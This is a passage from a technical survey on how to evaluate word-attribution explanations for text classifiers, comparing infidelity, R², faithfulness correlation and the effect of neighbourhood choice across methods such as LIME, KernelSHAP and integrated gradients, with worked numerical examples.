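Some evidence suggests that low infidelity helps people, though it comes from images. Yeh and colleagues trained one model to recognise birds and frogs from the picture and another to rely on a caption beside it. They showed 16 people explanations of both models and asked which half of the input each model used.

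| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Attribution that minimises infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

The explanations rank in the same order in both columns, but guessing gives 50%, so only the last one clearly helped. It also had an advantage, because the researchers computed infidelity by removing the left or right half of the input, which is almost what they asked participants about.

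### Surrogate error and R²

The idea of local fidelity comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They required an explanation to match how the model behaves near the input, even if it fails elsewhere. LIME's linear surrogate g minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z runs over the altered texts, f is the classifier's probability and π(z) is the weight for closeness to the original, which Ribeiro and colleagues measure by cosine distance for text. They also cap the number of words with non-zero coefficients, so LIME predicts that all the other words have no effect at all.

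Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, use the same kind of error as an evaluation metric:

NF = E[(g(x′) − f(x′))²], with x′ drawn from a neighbourhood of x.

This score is called neighbourhood fidelity, a confusing name because it measures error, so lower is better. It differs from infidelity in that the surrogate predicts the output itself and has its own intercept, so it can be wrong even about the original text. Infidelity predicts changes from s(x), so its prediction for the original text is always right.

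A mean squared error is hard to interpret without knowing how much the output varies. In the image experiments by Yeh and colleagues, the gradient method (multiplied by the input) had an infidelity of 2.38 on handwritten digits, 15.99 on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.25 on ImageNet. These numbers say little about where the method works best, because the models and the alterations differ. R² corrects for this by dividing by the variation in the output:

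R² = 1 − Σ(ŝ − s)² / Σ(s − s̄)².

Here ŝ is the predicted output and s̄ is the classifier's mean output over the altered texts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this score, under the name "faithfulness", for a DistilBERT classifier on film reviews and estimates it from 10,000 random maskings of each review.

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the attribution predicts no better than the constant s̄. For "Warm, funny, overlong", s̄ is 0.73, the mean over all eight versions, including the original. R² is 0.67 for occlusion and 0.85 for the Shapley values.

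R² can be negative for an attribution that wasn't fitted to these outputs. In a regression with an intercept, it can't be negative on the data used for the fit, because the model can always predict the mean. A blank attribution, with zero for every word, gets −0.64 here because it predicts 0.90 for every version, when the mean is only 0.73. R² also has no lower limit, so a few bad texts can dominate an average. If a method scores 0.85 on 99 reviews and −138 on one, its average is −0.54.

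### Agreement at the original text alone

Plumb and colleagues also report point fidelity, which tests the surrogate only at x. They include it because earlier work did, but they note the objection that it can mislead because it doesn't measure whether an explanation holds across the neighbourhood.

The three-word review shows how badly this test can mislead. Used as a linear model, the Shapley values start from the empty text's 0.50 and add the attribution of every word present. They predict 0.50 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.90 for the full review, which exactly matches the classifier's output. But an attribution that gives 0.4 to "overlong" and nothing to the other words also predicts 0.90. Any attribution with the completeness property passes this test, however it divides the credit among the words.

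*To trust or not to trust an explanation* presents a set of metrics for linear explanations. It makes the test less trivial by keeping only the K words the user will see. Its "local concordance" is 1 minus the absolute error at x, with a minimum of 0. SHAP always scores 1 with all the words, but may score lower with fewer. Keeping only "funny" and "warm" gives a prediction of 1.0 and a concordance of 0.9. This is a reasonable check on a shortened explanation, but it still covers only one text.

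### Faithfulness correlation

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, ask for less than infidelity does. They want the change in output to be proportional to the sum of the missing features' attributions, but not necessarily equal to it. They fix the number n of features to remove, draw random sets S of that size, replace them with baseline values and compute

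FC(φ) = corr(Σ φᵢ over S, s(x) − s(x without S)).

A higher correlation is better. A 19-word sentence has only 171 pairs of words, so a researcher can test every pair. For larger sets of words or longer texts, researchers have to sample, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that the estimate may then be inaccurate. Shanklin and colleagues note that the correlation is defined only if both quantities vary. An attribution that gives every word the same number therefore has no correlation score, but infidelity can still assess it.

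With two words removed from the three-word review, the correlation is 0.97 for occlusion and almost 1 for the Shapley values. Multiplying the Shapley values by ten doesn't change their correlation, and neither does adding 0.2 to each. Every removal takes out two words, so the addition increases every predicted fall by the same 0.4, which has no effect on a correlation. The new values are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so "overlong" now counts as praise. Faithfulness correlation at a fixed n can therefore be nearly perfect for an attribution with a wrong sign. Adding 0.2 to each value raises infidelity from 0.0075 to 0.165.

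Infidelity developed from an earlier correlation measure of this kind. Yeh and colleagues replaced correlation with squared error partly because squared error is easier to optimise. They also wanted to allow alterations other than setting a group of features to a single baseline.

### Rescaling an attribution before scoring it

Multiplying an attribution by ten drastically changes its infidelity. The Shapley values become 2, 3 and −1, so the predicted fall for removing "warm" and "funny" is 5 instead of 0.5. Infidelity rises from 0.0075 to 7.04, and R² falls from 0.85 to −138. The blank attribution, with an infidelity of 0.083, now scores far better than the scaled Shapley values, even though their proportions are still right.

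Some researchers consider this unfair to methods whose numbers were never meant to be in units of s, so they first multiply each attribution by the factor that fits best. Captum offers this as an option. With Δ for the actual fall, the factor is

β = E[(φ·I) Δ] / E[(φ·I)²].

Yeh and colleagues also applied "optimal scaling" before computing their published infidelity values, although their definition of infidelity doesn't include it. Captum leaves this scaling option off by default, so its default results aren't comparable with theirs.

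After refitting, infidelity equals E[Δ²](1 − c²), where c is a correlation computed without subtracting the means. On a single text, E[Δ²] is the same for every method, so the ranking depends only on c². The refitted score is therefore similar to faithfulness correlation and no longer tests magnitude. The table shows the effect of refitting on the three-word review, where φ denotes the Shapley values.

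| Attribution for warm, funny, overlong | Infidelity | Refitted infidelity | R² | Correlation, two words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion: 0.10, 0.20, −0.05 | 0.0168 | 0.0082 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| φ: 0.2, 0.3, −0.1 | 0.0075 | 0.0072 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 10φ: 2, 3, −1 | 7.04 | 0.0072 | −138 | 1.00 |
| Wrong sign on "overlong": 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.0389 | 0.0219 | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| −φ: −0.2, −0.3, 0.1 | 0.330 | 0.0072 | −5.5 | −1.00 |

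Refitting nearly eliminates the difference between occlusion and the Shapley values, but it hides a real fault in occlusion. Occlusion's factor is 1.51, so the actual falls tend to be about 1.5 times as large as it predicts.

The last row shows a worse problem. An attribution with every sign reversed gets the same refitted score as the correct one, because the formula allows β to be negative. Anyone who uses this option should check the sign of β and preferably report β along with the score.

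The score also depends on whether β is fitted once per method or once per text. Fitting one β per method over the whole test set corrects the method's units, but if the method overstates effects in some reviews and understates them in others, those errors still count against it. Fitting a separate β for each text, as in Captum's formula, removes those errors from the score too. Fitting per text is reasonable when users will look only at the proportions between words, but not when they will take 0.2 to mean that the probability falls by 0.2.

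### Turning gradients and relevance into predictions

Computing infidelity requires a predicted change for every removal, and some methods don't supply one directly. LIME's coefficients give the change in its surrogate's output when a word is removed. SHAP values generally have to be converted. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* turns them into linear weights by dividing each value by the feature's distance from its background value. If a word is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, that distance is 1 and the values don't change.

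A gradient is a rate of change, so predicting a change in s requires multiplying the gradient by the change in the input. Suppose a word's embedding has two entries, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.2, and replacing the word with the baseline lowers the entries by 0.4 and 0.5. The predicted fall in s is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Many studies instead report the L2 norm of the gradient as the word's attribution, which here is 0.54 and doesn't predict any particular change. If a study enters such norms into infidelity unchanged, the gradient method will do badly largely because of the norm, not the gradient itself.

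Even the correct product is exact only for a linear model, and with a curved one it extrapolates a long way, because removing a word is a large change to the input. Plumb and colleagues point out that a gradient depends only on the model and the input, so it cannot be fitted to a wider neighbourhood as a surrogate can.

Yeh and colleagues call the raw gradient a "local" attribution and its product with the input a "global" one, and they rank the two kinds separately. Captum requires users to test local attributions with real-valued changes and global ones with present-or-absent changes. Integrated gradients comes in both versions, and the usual one includes the multiplication, so its numbers are in units of s. The method guarantees only the total of these numbers, so reading a single number as the effect of removing that word is an extra assumption.

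Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score itself rather than its difference from a baseline. If the logit is 3.2 and the words' attributions sum to 3.2, they predict that removing every word will lower the logit by 3.2. If the empty text has a logit of 0.4, the actual drop is 2.8. An evaluator can subtract the 0.4 from the attributions before scoring, but must then choose how to divide it among the words.

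### Logits or probabilities

A model can be linear in log-odds but not in probability. For example, suppose a classifier's log-odds for "positive" start at 0 for an empty text and rise by 2 for each of the words "warm" and "funny". On the log-odds scale, the attribution (2, 2) has an infidelity of zero. On the probability scale, the review "warm, funny" scores 0.98, removing either word lowers this by 0.10, and removing both lowers it by 0.48. No pair of numbers can predict all three drops, so every attribution has some error on this scale, even though the classifier is the same.

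The attribution and the test must therefore use the same s. If a researcher computes the attribution (2, 2) from logits but tests it on probabilities, it predicts a fall of 2 where the actual fall is 0.10, much like the tenfold rescaling. Such mismatches are easy to make because papers use different outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues define LIME for probabilities, whereas Sarpong and Commey use logits for multi-class problems and Kang and colleagues use them for film reviews.

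Logits have another weakness when the network has one for each class. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that adding the same quantity to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. In the paper's image example, the added quantity depends on one corner of a late layer of the network. The altered network gives the same predictions, but attributions computed from its logits are strongly distorted. In a text classifier, the added quantity could depend on whether the word "cop" is present. An attribution that gives "cop" a large number would then score better on infidelity for the "positive" logit, although the added quantity doesn't change any prediction. Using the difference between two classes' logits avoids the problem because the added quantity cancels out.

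Researchers disagree about whether to compute attributions from probabilities or logits. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally favours probabilities, including for integrated gradients, and suggests the logarithm of the probability as a third option. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods of the integrated-gradients type did better with logits, but its benchmark is for image models, so the result may not hold for text. Anyone reporting a ranking should at least state which scale they used, and the ranking is more convincing if it holds on both.

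### Words that work together

Some errors arise because an attribution gives one number per word, which can't express that two words act as a unit, whichever method computes it. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Masking "never" changes the prediction from positive to negative, and methods such as LIME and SHAP give positive numbers to both "never" and "fails". Those numbers predict that removing both words will lower the positive score more than removing either one. But the classifier may well still label "Her acting to impress" as positive.

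Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, adds terms for groups of words, which lets its surrogate represent such cases. They also report a removal score alongside R². To compute it, they use the surrogate to find the r words whose joint removal is predicted to change the output most, then measure the actual change. A surrogate can score well by identifying the right words even if its estimate of the size of the effect is wrong, an error that only R² would reveal.

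Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged the same limit for LIME, noting that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. These scores therefore depend on the model as well as the method. Plumb and colleagues trained networks on tabular data with a penalty for being hard to approximate linearly. This reduced the error of existing methods' explanations by at least 25% and slightly improved the networks' accuracy. A low R² on one classifier doesn't prove that a method is bad, so methods should be compared on the same classifier and texts.

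### Testing a surrogate on new samples

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating LIME's faithfulness on the same altered texts used to fit the surrogate. This makes the surrogate look better than it is, especially on long texts. Plumb and colleagues note that when their local linear fit has fewer samples than features, its error is zero because it can pass through every point, whatever the outputs are.

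More samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. Even if the outputs were pure noise, unrelated to which words are missing, an ordinary least-squares fit with d words and m samples would have an expected R² of d/(m − 1) on its own samples. With 1,000 samples, that is 0.02 for a 19-word sentence from SST-2 and 0.23 for a 227-word review from IMDb. On new samples, the same fit would do slightly worse than always predicting the mean output. LIME limits this effect by capping the number of words, but choosing those words using the same samples brings some of it back.

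Comparing methods on LIME's own samples gives LIME an unfair advantage over integrated gradients and occlusion, because only LIME is fitted to those samples. Testing on newly drawn altered texts removes that advantage, but LIME still benefits from having minimised this type of error in a similar neighbourhood. However, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *S-LIME* that LIME's surrogate may degenerate when the neighbourhood is too narrow.

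## How the choice of neighbourhood decides which attribution is best

The neighbourhood is the distribution from which a researcher draws the altered texts for a local fidelity score. Changing it can reverse a ranking. For "Warm, funny, overlong", testing only single-word removals would put occlusion ahead of the Shapley values. A two-word review shows exactly where the order changes.

### A reversal in two words

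Suppose a classifier gives the review "not good" a 0.9 probability of being negative. It gives "good" alone 0.1, "not" alone 0.6 and an empty text 0.5. Occlusion scores each word by how much removing it lowers s, the probability of "negative", so "not" scores 0.8 (0.9 − 0.1) and "good" scores 0.3 (0.9 − 0.6).

The Shapley values are quite different. Adding "not" raises s by 0.1 when the text is empty and by 0.8 when it already contains "good", so its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Adding "good" lowers s by 0.4 when the text is empty and raises it by 0.3 when it already contains "not", so its Shapley value is −0.05. The two attributions disagree even on whether "good" counts for or against the prediction.

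Infidelity, the mean squared gap between predicted and actual falls in s, can favour either of them.

| Removed | Actual fall | Occlusion predicts | Squared gap | Shapley values predict | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.1225 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.05 | 0.1225 |
| both | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.49 | 0.4 | 0 |

Removing one word at a time gives occlusion an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values an infidelity of 0.1225. Always removing both words gives occlusion 0.49 and the Shapley values 0. The two attributions tie when a fifth of the removals take out both words, which happens when each word is deleted independently with a probability of one third. Occlusion ranks first at lower deletion rates, and the Shapley values do at higher ones.

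Some other attribution may have lower infidelity than both. When the three removals are equally likely, the lowest possible infidelity is 0.054, compared with 0.082 for the Shapley values and 0.163 for occlusion. The attribution with the lowest infidelity gives "not" about 0.57 and "good" about 0.07, so "good" now counts slightly towards "negative". The score for "good" that minimises infidelity becomes negative only when more than 60% of the removals take out both words, so even the sign of a word's attribution can depend on the neighbourhood.

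### Eight methods, each best in its own neighbourhood

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that something similar holds for eight attribution methods. Each method returns the linear model g that solves

g* = argmin E[ℓ(f, g)],

where f is the classifier, ℓ is a loss that measures how far g is from f, and the average runs over altered inputs from a neighbourhood. The weights of g* are the attribution. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

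| Method | How the input changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One feature at a time, chosen at random | Squared error |
| LIME | Random features go missing, with more weight on inputs close to the original | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random features go missing, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Gaussian noise added to every feature | Squared error |
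| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added to every feature | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input shrinks by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | The whole input shrinks by a factor very close to 1 | Gradient matching |

Squared error compares the outputs of the classifier f and the linear surrogate g, except for occlusion, where g predicts the change in f's output. Gradient matching uses the squared distance between their gradients. Because g is linear, its gradient is the same everywhere, so the best match is the average of f's gradients over the neighbourhood. SmoothGrad is this average over noisy copies of the input. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients is the average over scaled-down copies, multiplied by the input.

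Layer-wise relevance propagation falls outside this scheme because it can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, whereas a fit depends only on the function. Gradient methods that discard the sign, for example by taking the L2 norm, also fall outside it because they can't reproduce a model with negative weights.

If one of these methods minimises the same loss over the same neighbourhood that an evaluator uses to test attributions, that method will score best, apart from sampling error. A ranking by local fidelity therefore partly measures how closely each method's neighbourhood resembles the evaluator's.

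Han and colleagues also found this effect in a test that uses only the order of the features. They trained a small neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 test cases, they altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly change the output if the ranking is right. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. Their results on credit applications were consistent with this, but they didn't test text classifiers.

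### The no-free-lunch theorem

The same paper proves a general limit on explanations. Let G be the set of permitted surrogates, such as all linear models, and define

d(f, G) = min over g in G of the largest loss of g on any input.

According to the theorem, however well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). Here d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate in G can achieve when approximating f.

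The proof uses a new neighbourhood made up of the points on the straight line between the original input and the input where the explanation makes its worst error. The explanation's worst error on this neighbourhood is therefore its worst error overall, which is at least d(f, G) because d(f, G) is the smallest worst error that any permitted surrogate achieves.

For "not good", every linear surrogate is off by at least 0.175 on at least one of the four possible texts. Occlusion, used as a surrogate, is exactly right for the three texts that keep at least one word. But it predicts −0.2 for the empty text, which is 0.7 too low and not a valid probability.

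If the classifier is linear in the presence of words, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem isn't useful. Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP can then all recover the same weights. The choice of neighbourhood matters more when words interact strongly, as "not" and "good" do.

The theorem is less useful for ranking attribution methods than its name suggests. It concerns the largest error in a neighbourhood, whereas infidelity and R² use averages. The second neighbourhood is built around the explanation's worst case, which may be a text that nobody would write or test. The theorem also doesn't show that another explanation does better there, so it doesn't prove that two methods ever swap ranks. The two-word example proves that they can, but only for an invented classifier.

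### Neighbourhoods made by deleting words

Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe what LIME's standard software does with a text of d different words. It picks a number from 1 to d, with every number equally likely, and deletes that many words at random. If a deleted word occurs ten times, all ten copies go. The software then weights each altered text by its cosine distance from the original, which gives

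weight = exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²).

Here t is the share of distinct words that are missing, and ν is the kernel width, which controls how fast the weight falls as t grows. The weight doesn't depend on which words are missing, so removing only "the" from a review gives the same weight as removing only "terrible".

The default width is 0.25, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. A text with half its words missing has a weight of 0.50 at the default width but only 0.014 at 0.1, so the two widths effectively define different neighbourhoods.

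KernelSHAP also deletes words at random, but it weights a text with k of its d words left by

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k)),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from d. This weight is infinite for the full text and the empty one, so the surrogate has to match both exactly. That is why the Shapley values were right about the removal of both words from "not good".

The formulas favour very different texts, though they look similar in purpose. The table shows the results for a sentence of 19 different words, the average length in SST-2. It excludes the full and empty texts for KernelSHAP and only the full text for the others.

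| Neighbourhood | Share of weight on texts missing one or two words | Share on texts with only one or two words left |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 100% | 0% |
| LIME, width 0.1 | 47% | almost 0% |
| LIME, default width | 22% | 0.4% |
| KernelSHAP | 23% | 23% |
| Each word deleted with probability 0.2 | 23% | almost 0% |
| Each word deleted with probability 0.5 | 0.04% | 0.04% |

KernelSHAP gives nearly a quarter of its weight to texts of one or two words, while LIME gives them almost none. A classifier may behave quite differently on such short texts than on nearly complete sentences. An evaluator who deletes each word with probability 0.5 will rarely test either kind of text, though that probability may seem neutral.

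Some researchers use neighbourhoods closer to the original text. *LAMP* (2025) builds surrogates from the reasons a language model gives for its own answers and compares them with LIME. For LIME, it makes 50 copies of each text and deletes each word with a probability between 0.10 and 0.30. Every rate in that range would rank occlusion above the Shapley values in the two-word example. LAMP then scores the surrogates by their squared error on rewritten texts instead of on further deletions.

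### Weighting neighbours is a way of choosing them

A kernel width and a deletion rate may seem to be separate settings, but Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, show that they do the same job. Drawing texts from one distribution and weighting them gives the same solution, with unlimited samples, as drawing them from a reweighted distribution and counting them equally. In the version of LIME they analyse, every missing feature reduces the weight by the same factor. The weighting then amounts to deleting each feature independently with probability

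1 / (1 + exp(1/σ²)),

where σ is that version's kernel width. A width of 1 corresponds to a deletion rate of 27%, and a width of 0.5 to 1.8%. With this kernel, the two attributions for "not good" swap ranks at a width of about 1.2. Nothing about the classifier or the attributions has to change.

The equivalence fails when the number of samples is limited. Tan and colleagues work with images, for which LIME switches each region off with probability 0.5 and uses a default width of 0.25. With 20 regions, a sample with half of them switched off has a weight of about 10^−70. Only about two samples in 100,000 have at most one region switched off, so nearly all the samples have almost no weight. LIME also penalises large coefficients, and this penalty then dominates the fit and pulls the attribution towards zero. Sampling directly from the reweighted distribution avoids the problem.

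LIME for text is less affected by this problem, because it samples small deletions as often as large ones and its weights fall more slowly as more words are deleted. Narrowing the kernel width still leaves fewer texts with enough weight to affect the fit. An evaluator who wants to know how a classifier behaves after small changes should therefore sample small changes directly rather than narrow the kernel.

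### Noise on embeddings and sentences from a generator

SmoothGrad's neighbourhood consists of the original text's embeddings with Gaussian noise added, rather than altered sentences. A noisy embedding generally doesn't correspond to any word. The changes can be much smaller than those made by deletion, which removes at least one whole word. Like the plain gradient, SmoothGrad therefore has to extrapolate when an evaluator tests it by deletion.

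In *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples*, Cai, Ntoutsi and colleagues (2023) argue for neighbours that read like real text, because deleting words ignores the links between them and leaves meaningless fragments. Deletion also produces few neighbours for short texts. The Yelp reviews in their experiments average about nine words, and a nine-word review has only about 500 possible versions.

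XPROA uses an autoencoder, a network that turns a text into a short vector and turns vectors back into text. It starts from real reviews that the classifier puts in the opposite class and moves in small steps between their vectors and the original's. It decodes the vectors along the way and keeps the closest texts from each class, up to 400 in total. XPROB puts words from the original into real reviews from the opposite class, using word-pair frequencies to find where they fit. Both methods then fit a linear surrogate, with weights based on cosine distance.

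These neighbours contain words that the original doesn't, and the surrogate scores those words too. For the review "i love this story", XPROA's explanation included "hate" as a word that would push the prediction towards "negative", which deleting words could never reveal. However, "love" is now compared with the words the generator tends to put in its place rather than with its absence. Cai and colleagues found that XPROA's explanations depend heavily on the generator, which is one reason they developed XPROB.

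Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) control the changes more closely in *LIME-LLM*. They blank out chosen words and have the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill only the blanks. Half of the 20 neighbours for each text are meant to keep the predicted class, and half to change it. They tested BERT classifiers on 50 sentences from SST-2 and measured how well each attribution separated the words that human annotators had marked as important from the rest, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

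| Method | Score on SST-2 |
|---|---|
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 |
| SHAP, in a version that groups words | 0.529 |
| LIME | 0.510 |
| LLiMe, a surrogate fitted to free paraphrases | 0.439 |

The neighbourhood clearly matters, since LIME, LIME-LLM and LLiMe all fit surrogates but differ widely in how well they agree with annotators. Fluency can't be the whole reason, because LLiMe's paraphrases are fluent and it came last. But agreement with annotators measures plausibility, so these results can't show which attribution describes the classifier best. The instructions to the language model could also distort the surrogate. If "good" is blanked out and the language model has to preserve a positive prediction, it may fill the gap with "great". The surrogate is then fitted to a sample in which "good" is missing but s hasn't fallen, which makes the word look unimportant.

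### The distance that weights the neighbours

Even with the same altered texts, researchers can use different distances to decide which ones count as close. Cosine distance on word counts depends only on which words two texts share, while cosine distance on sentence embeddings is meant to capture similarity of meaning. Mihaila and colleagues compared these two distances and their average on SST-2, CoLA (sentences labelled as grammatical or not) and HateXplain (social media posts labelled as hateful, offensive or neither).

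| Dataset | Word counts | Sentence embeddings | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.655 | 0.697 | 0.681 |
| CoLA | 0.622 | 0.587 | 0.598 |
| HateXplain | 0.611 | 0.599 | 0.626 |

The best distance is different for each dataset. The paper concludes that averaging consistently helps, but its figures support that only for HateXplain. With 50 sentences per dataset, differences of a few hundredths may well be noise. The choice of distance still changes a ranking on SST-2, where LIME-LLM falls below integrated gradients when it uses word counts.

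Wasserstein distance gives each word in a text an equal weight, located at the word's embedding, and measures the least work needed to move one text's weights into the arrangement of the other's. Deleting a word means moving its weight to the remaining words, which takes little work if one of them has a similar meaning. A review that loses one of two near-synonyms therefore stays close to the original, whereas cosine distance on word counts is the same whichever word is deleted.

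Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues compared the two distances for explaining text generated by GPT-3.5 in *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025). They altered a prompt 30 times and fitted a linear surrogate that predicts how much the model's answer changes. This procedure uses a distance both to weight the altered prompts and to measure the change in the answer.

| Distance for weighting prompts | Distance between answers | Weighted squared error | Weighted R² |
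|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Cosine | 0.0172 | 0.32 |
| Wasserstein | Cosine | 0.0048 | 0.40 |
| Cosine | Wasserstein | 0.0216 | 0.42 |
| Wasserstein | Wasserstein | 0.0388 | 0.71 |

Comparing rows with the same distance between answers shows the effect of the weighting. Switching the weights from cosine to Wasserstein cuts the error by almost three quarters when the distance between answers is cosine, but nearly doubles it when that distance is Wasserstein. R² rises in both cases.

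The last row has both the best R² and the worst error. R² measures the error relative to the variation in the outputs, so R² and the error can both rise if the outputs vary more. Dehghani and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance for both purposes because of its R², but someone choosing by error would have rejected that combination.

The high R² also did not hold up with more altered prompts. With Wasserstein distance for both purposes, it was 0.71 with 32 altered prompts, 0.34 with 64 and 0.43 with 256. The small sample probably made the surrogate's fit look better than it was. The experiment concerns generated answers, so it is only indirect evidence about text classifiers, where s is already a single number and only the weighting needs a distance.

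### Good on average, poor near the input

A neighbourhood can contain few points close to the input, even though most people take "local" to mean close. In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) tested LIME with a random forest classifier on "half-moons", an artificial dataset in which two classes form interlocking crescents. They measured how well LIME's surrogate agreed with the classifier inside circles drawn around each input. For the three inputs they examined closely, agreement was clearly worse in small circles than in large ones.

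For numerical data, LIME draws points from the whole dataset and gives more weight to those near the input. Laugel and colleagues argue that this lets features that matter everywhere hide those that matter only locally. They tried a narrower kernel and a new method that finds the nearest point where the predicted class changes and samples around it. On a credit dataset, average agreement close to the inputs was 0.67 for standard LIME, 0.70 with the narrower kernel and 0.85 with the new method. On a tennis dataset, the narrower kernel did slightly worse than the standard one.

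However, a surrogate fitted to samples from around the boundary describes what separates the two classes there, which may differ from how s changes around the input itself. For example, if a review is positive with a probability of 0.99, the nearest negative version may be far away.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how much an average can conceal. Target-Model Skill compares a surrogate g with a simple reference predictor r:

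TMS = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f),

where D is the mean squared gap from the classifier f over a stated neighbourhood. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surrogate is no better than the reference. If the reference is the classifier's mean output on the test points, TMS is the same as R². Burger used the mean over the points that served to fit the surrogate.

The data were again half-moons, this time with a small neural network as the classifier. Burger chose 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided, added Gaussian noise to create neighbours, and fitted a logistic surrogate to 3,000 of them. He then tested the surrogate on 4,500 new neighbours.

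| Distance from the input | Share of test points | Mean squared gap | TMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.258 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.795 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.742 |

The surrogate's skill was 0.742 overall but only 0.258 close to the input. The overall error is an average of the three regions weighted by their share of test points, so the nearest region accounts for only about 9% of it. At the inputs, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average. The gap in skill may be smaller for other inputs, since all 50 lay on the boundary between the classes, where a curved classifier is hardest to approximate with a linear model.

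In another experiment, Burger explained 250 predictions of people's income that a random forest made from census data. He fitted each surrogate to similar people from the data, then shuffled some or all of the features among those people and fitted it again. Shuffling changed the top-ranked feature in 16 to 20% of cases, compared with 8% when he only drew a new sample. Yet the mean squared error on real people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Two attributions can therefore have almost the same local fidelity and still rank different features first, a difference that a deletion score detects.

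Both papers used toy or tabular data, so the size of these effects for text is unknown. Distance is also coarser when researchers perturb text by deleting words, because even the nearest neighbours lack a whole word. But the averaging problem is the same. For a 19-word sentence, LIME's default neighbourhood gives 78% of its weight to texts that lack three or more words. An attribution could score well in that neighbourhood and still be wrong about the effect of deleting one word.

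## Explanation error: measuring the distance from a ground truth

Deletion scores and local fidelity both test an attribution through the classifier's outputs on altered texts. A more direct test is to compare the attribution with the correct one. Explanation error is the distance between an attribution φ and a ground truth:

error(φ) = ‖φ − φ_true‖.

Measuring explanation error requires a correct attribution to compare against, and for a neural network this is usually unknown. Researchers therefore use special cases in which they can work out all or part of it in advance. Each case depends on an assumption, and the ranking of methods can change with the case and the distance measure.

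### Models simple enough to read

Logistic regression computes the log-odds of a class as a weighted sum of the features:

log-odds = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ.

Feature i therefore contributes wᵢxᵢ, and there are no interactions between features. In *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2021) used these terms as the ground truth. They did the same for naive Bayes, whose log-odds are also a sum with one term per feature. They tested LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output.

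The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the ground truth over 20 tabular datasets, for three ways of scaling the features before training.

| Model and scaling | LIME | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.497 | 0.396 | 0.550 |
| Logistic regression, lowest value 0 and highest 1 | 0.150 | 0.397 | 0.165 |
| Logistic regression, median and quartiles | 0.315 | 0.618 | 0.303 |
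| Naive Bayes, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.552 | 0.401 | 0.629 |
| Naive Bayes, lowest value 0 and highest 1 | 0.641 | 0.414 | 0.626 |
| Naive Bayes, median and quartiles | 0.596 | 0.401 | 0.628 |

With standardised features, permutation importance ranked first for both models. When the researchers used cosine or Euclidean similarity instead of Spearman correlation, LIME ranked first for both.

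Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues leave open why scaling matters so much for logistic regression and so little for naive Bayes. A likely reason is that scaling changes the ground truth for logistic regression. Its term wᵢxᵢ measures a feature's contribution relative to a value of zero, which is the average after standardising but the minimum after scaling from 0 to 1. If the weight for age is positive, someone of below-average age has a negative age term after standardising and a positive one after scaling from 0 to 1. The naive Bayes terms compare how likely a value is under each class, which doesn't depend on where zero is.

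For text, the zero point has a natural meaning if each feature is 1 when a word is present and 0 when it is absent. The term wᵢxᵢ is then the fall in log-odds when the word is removed.

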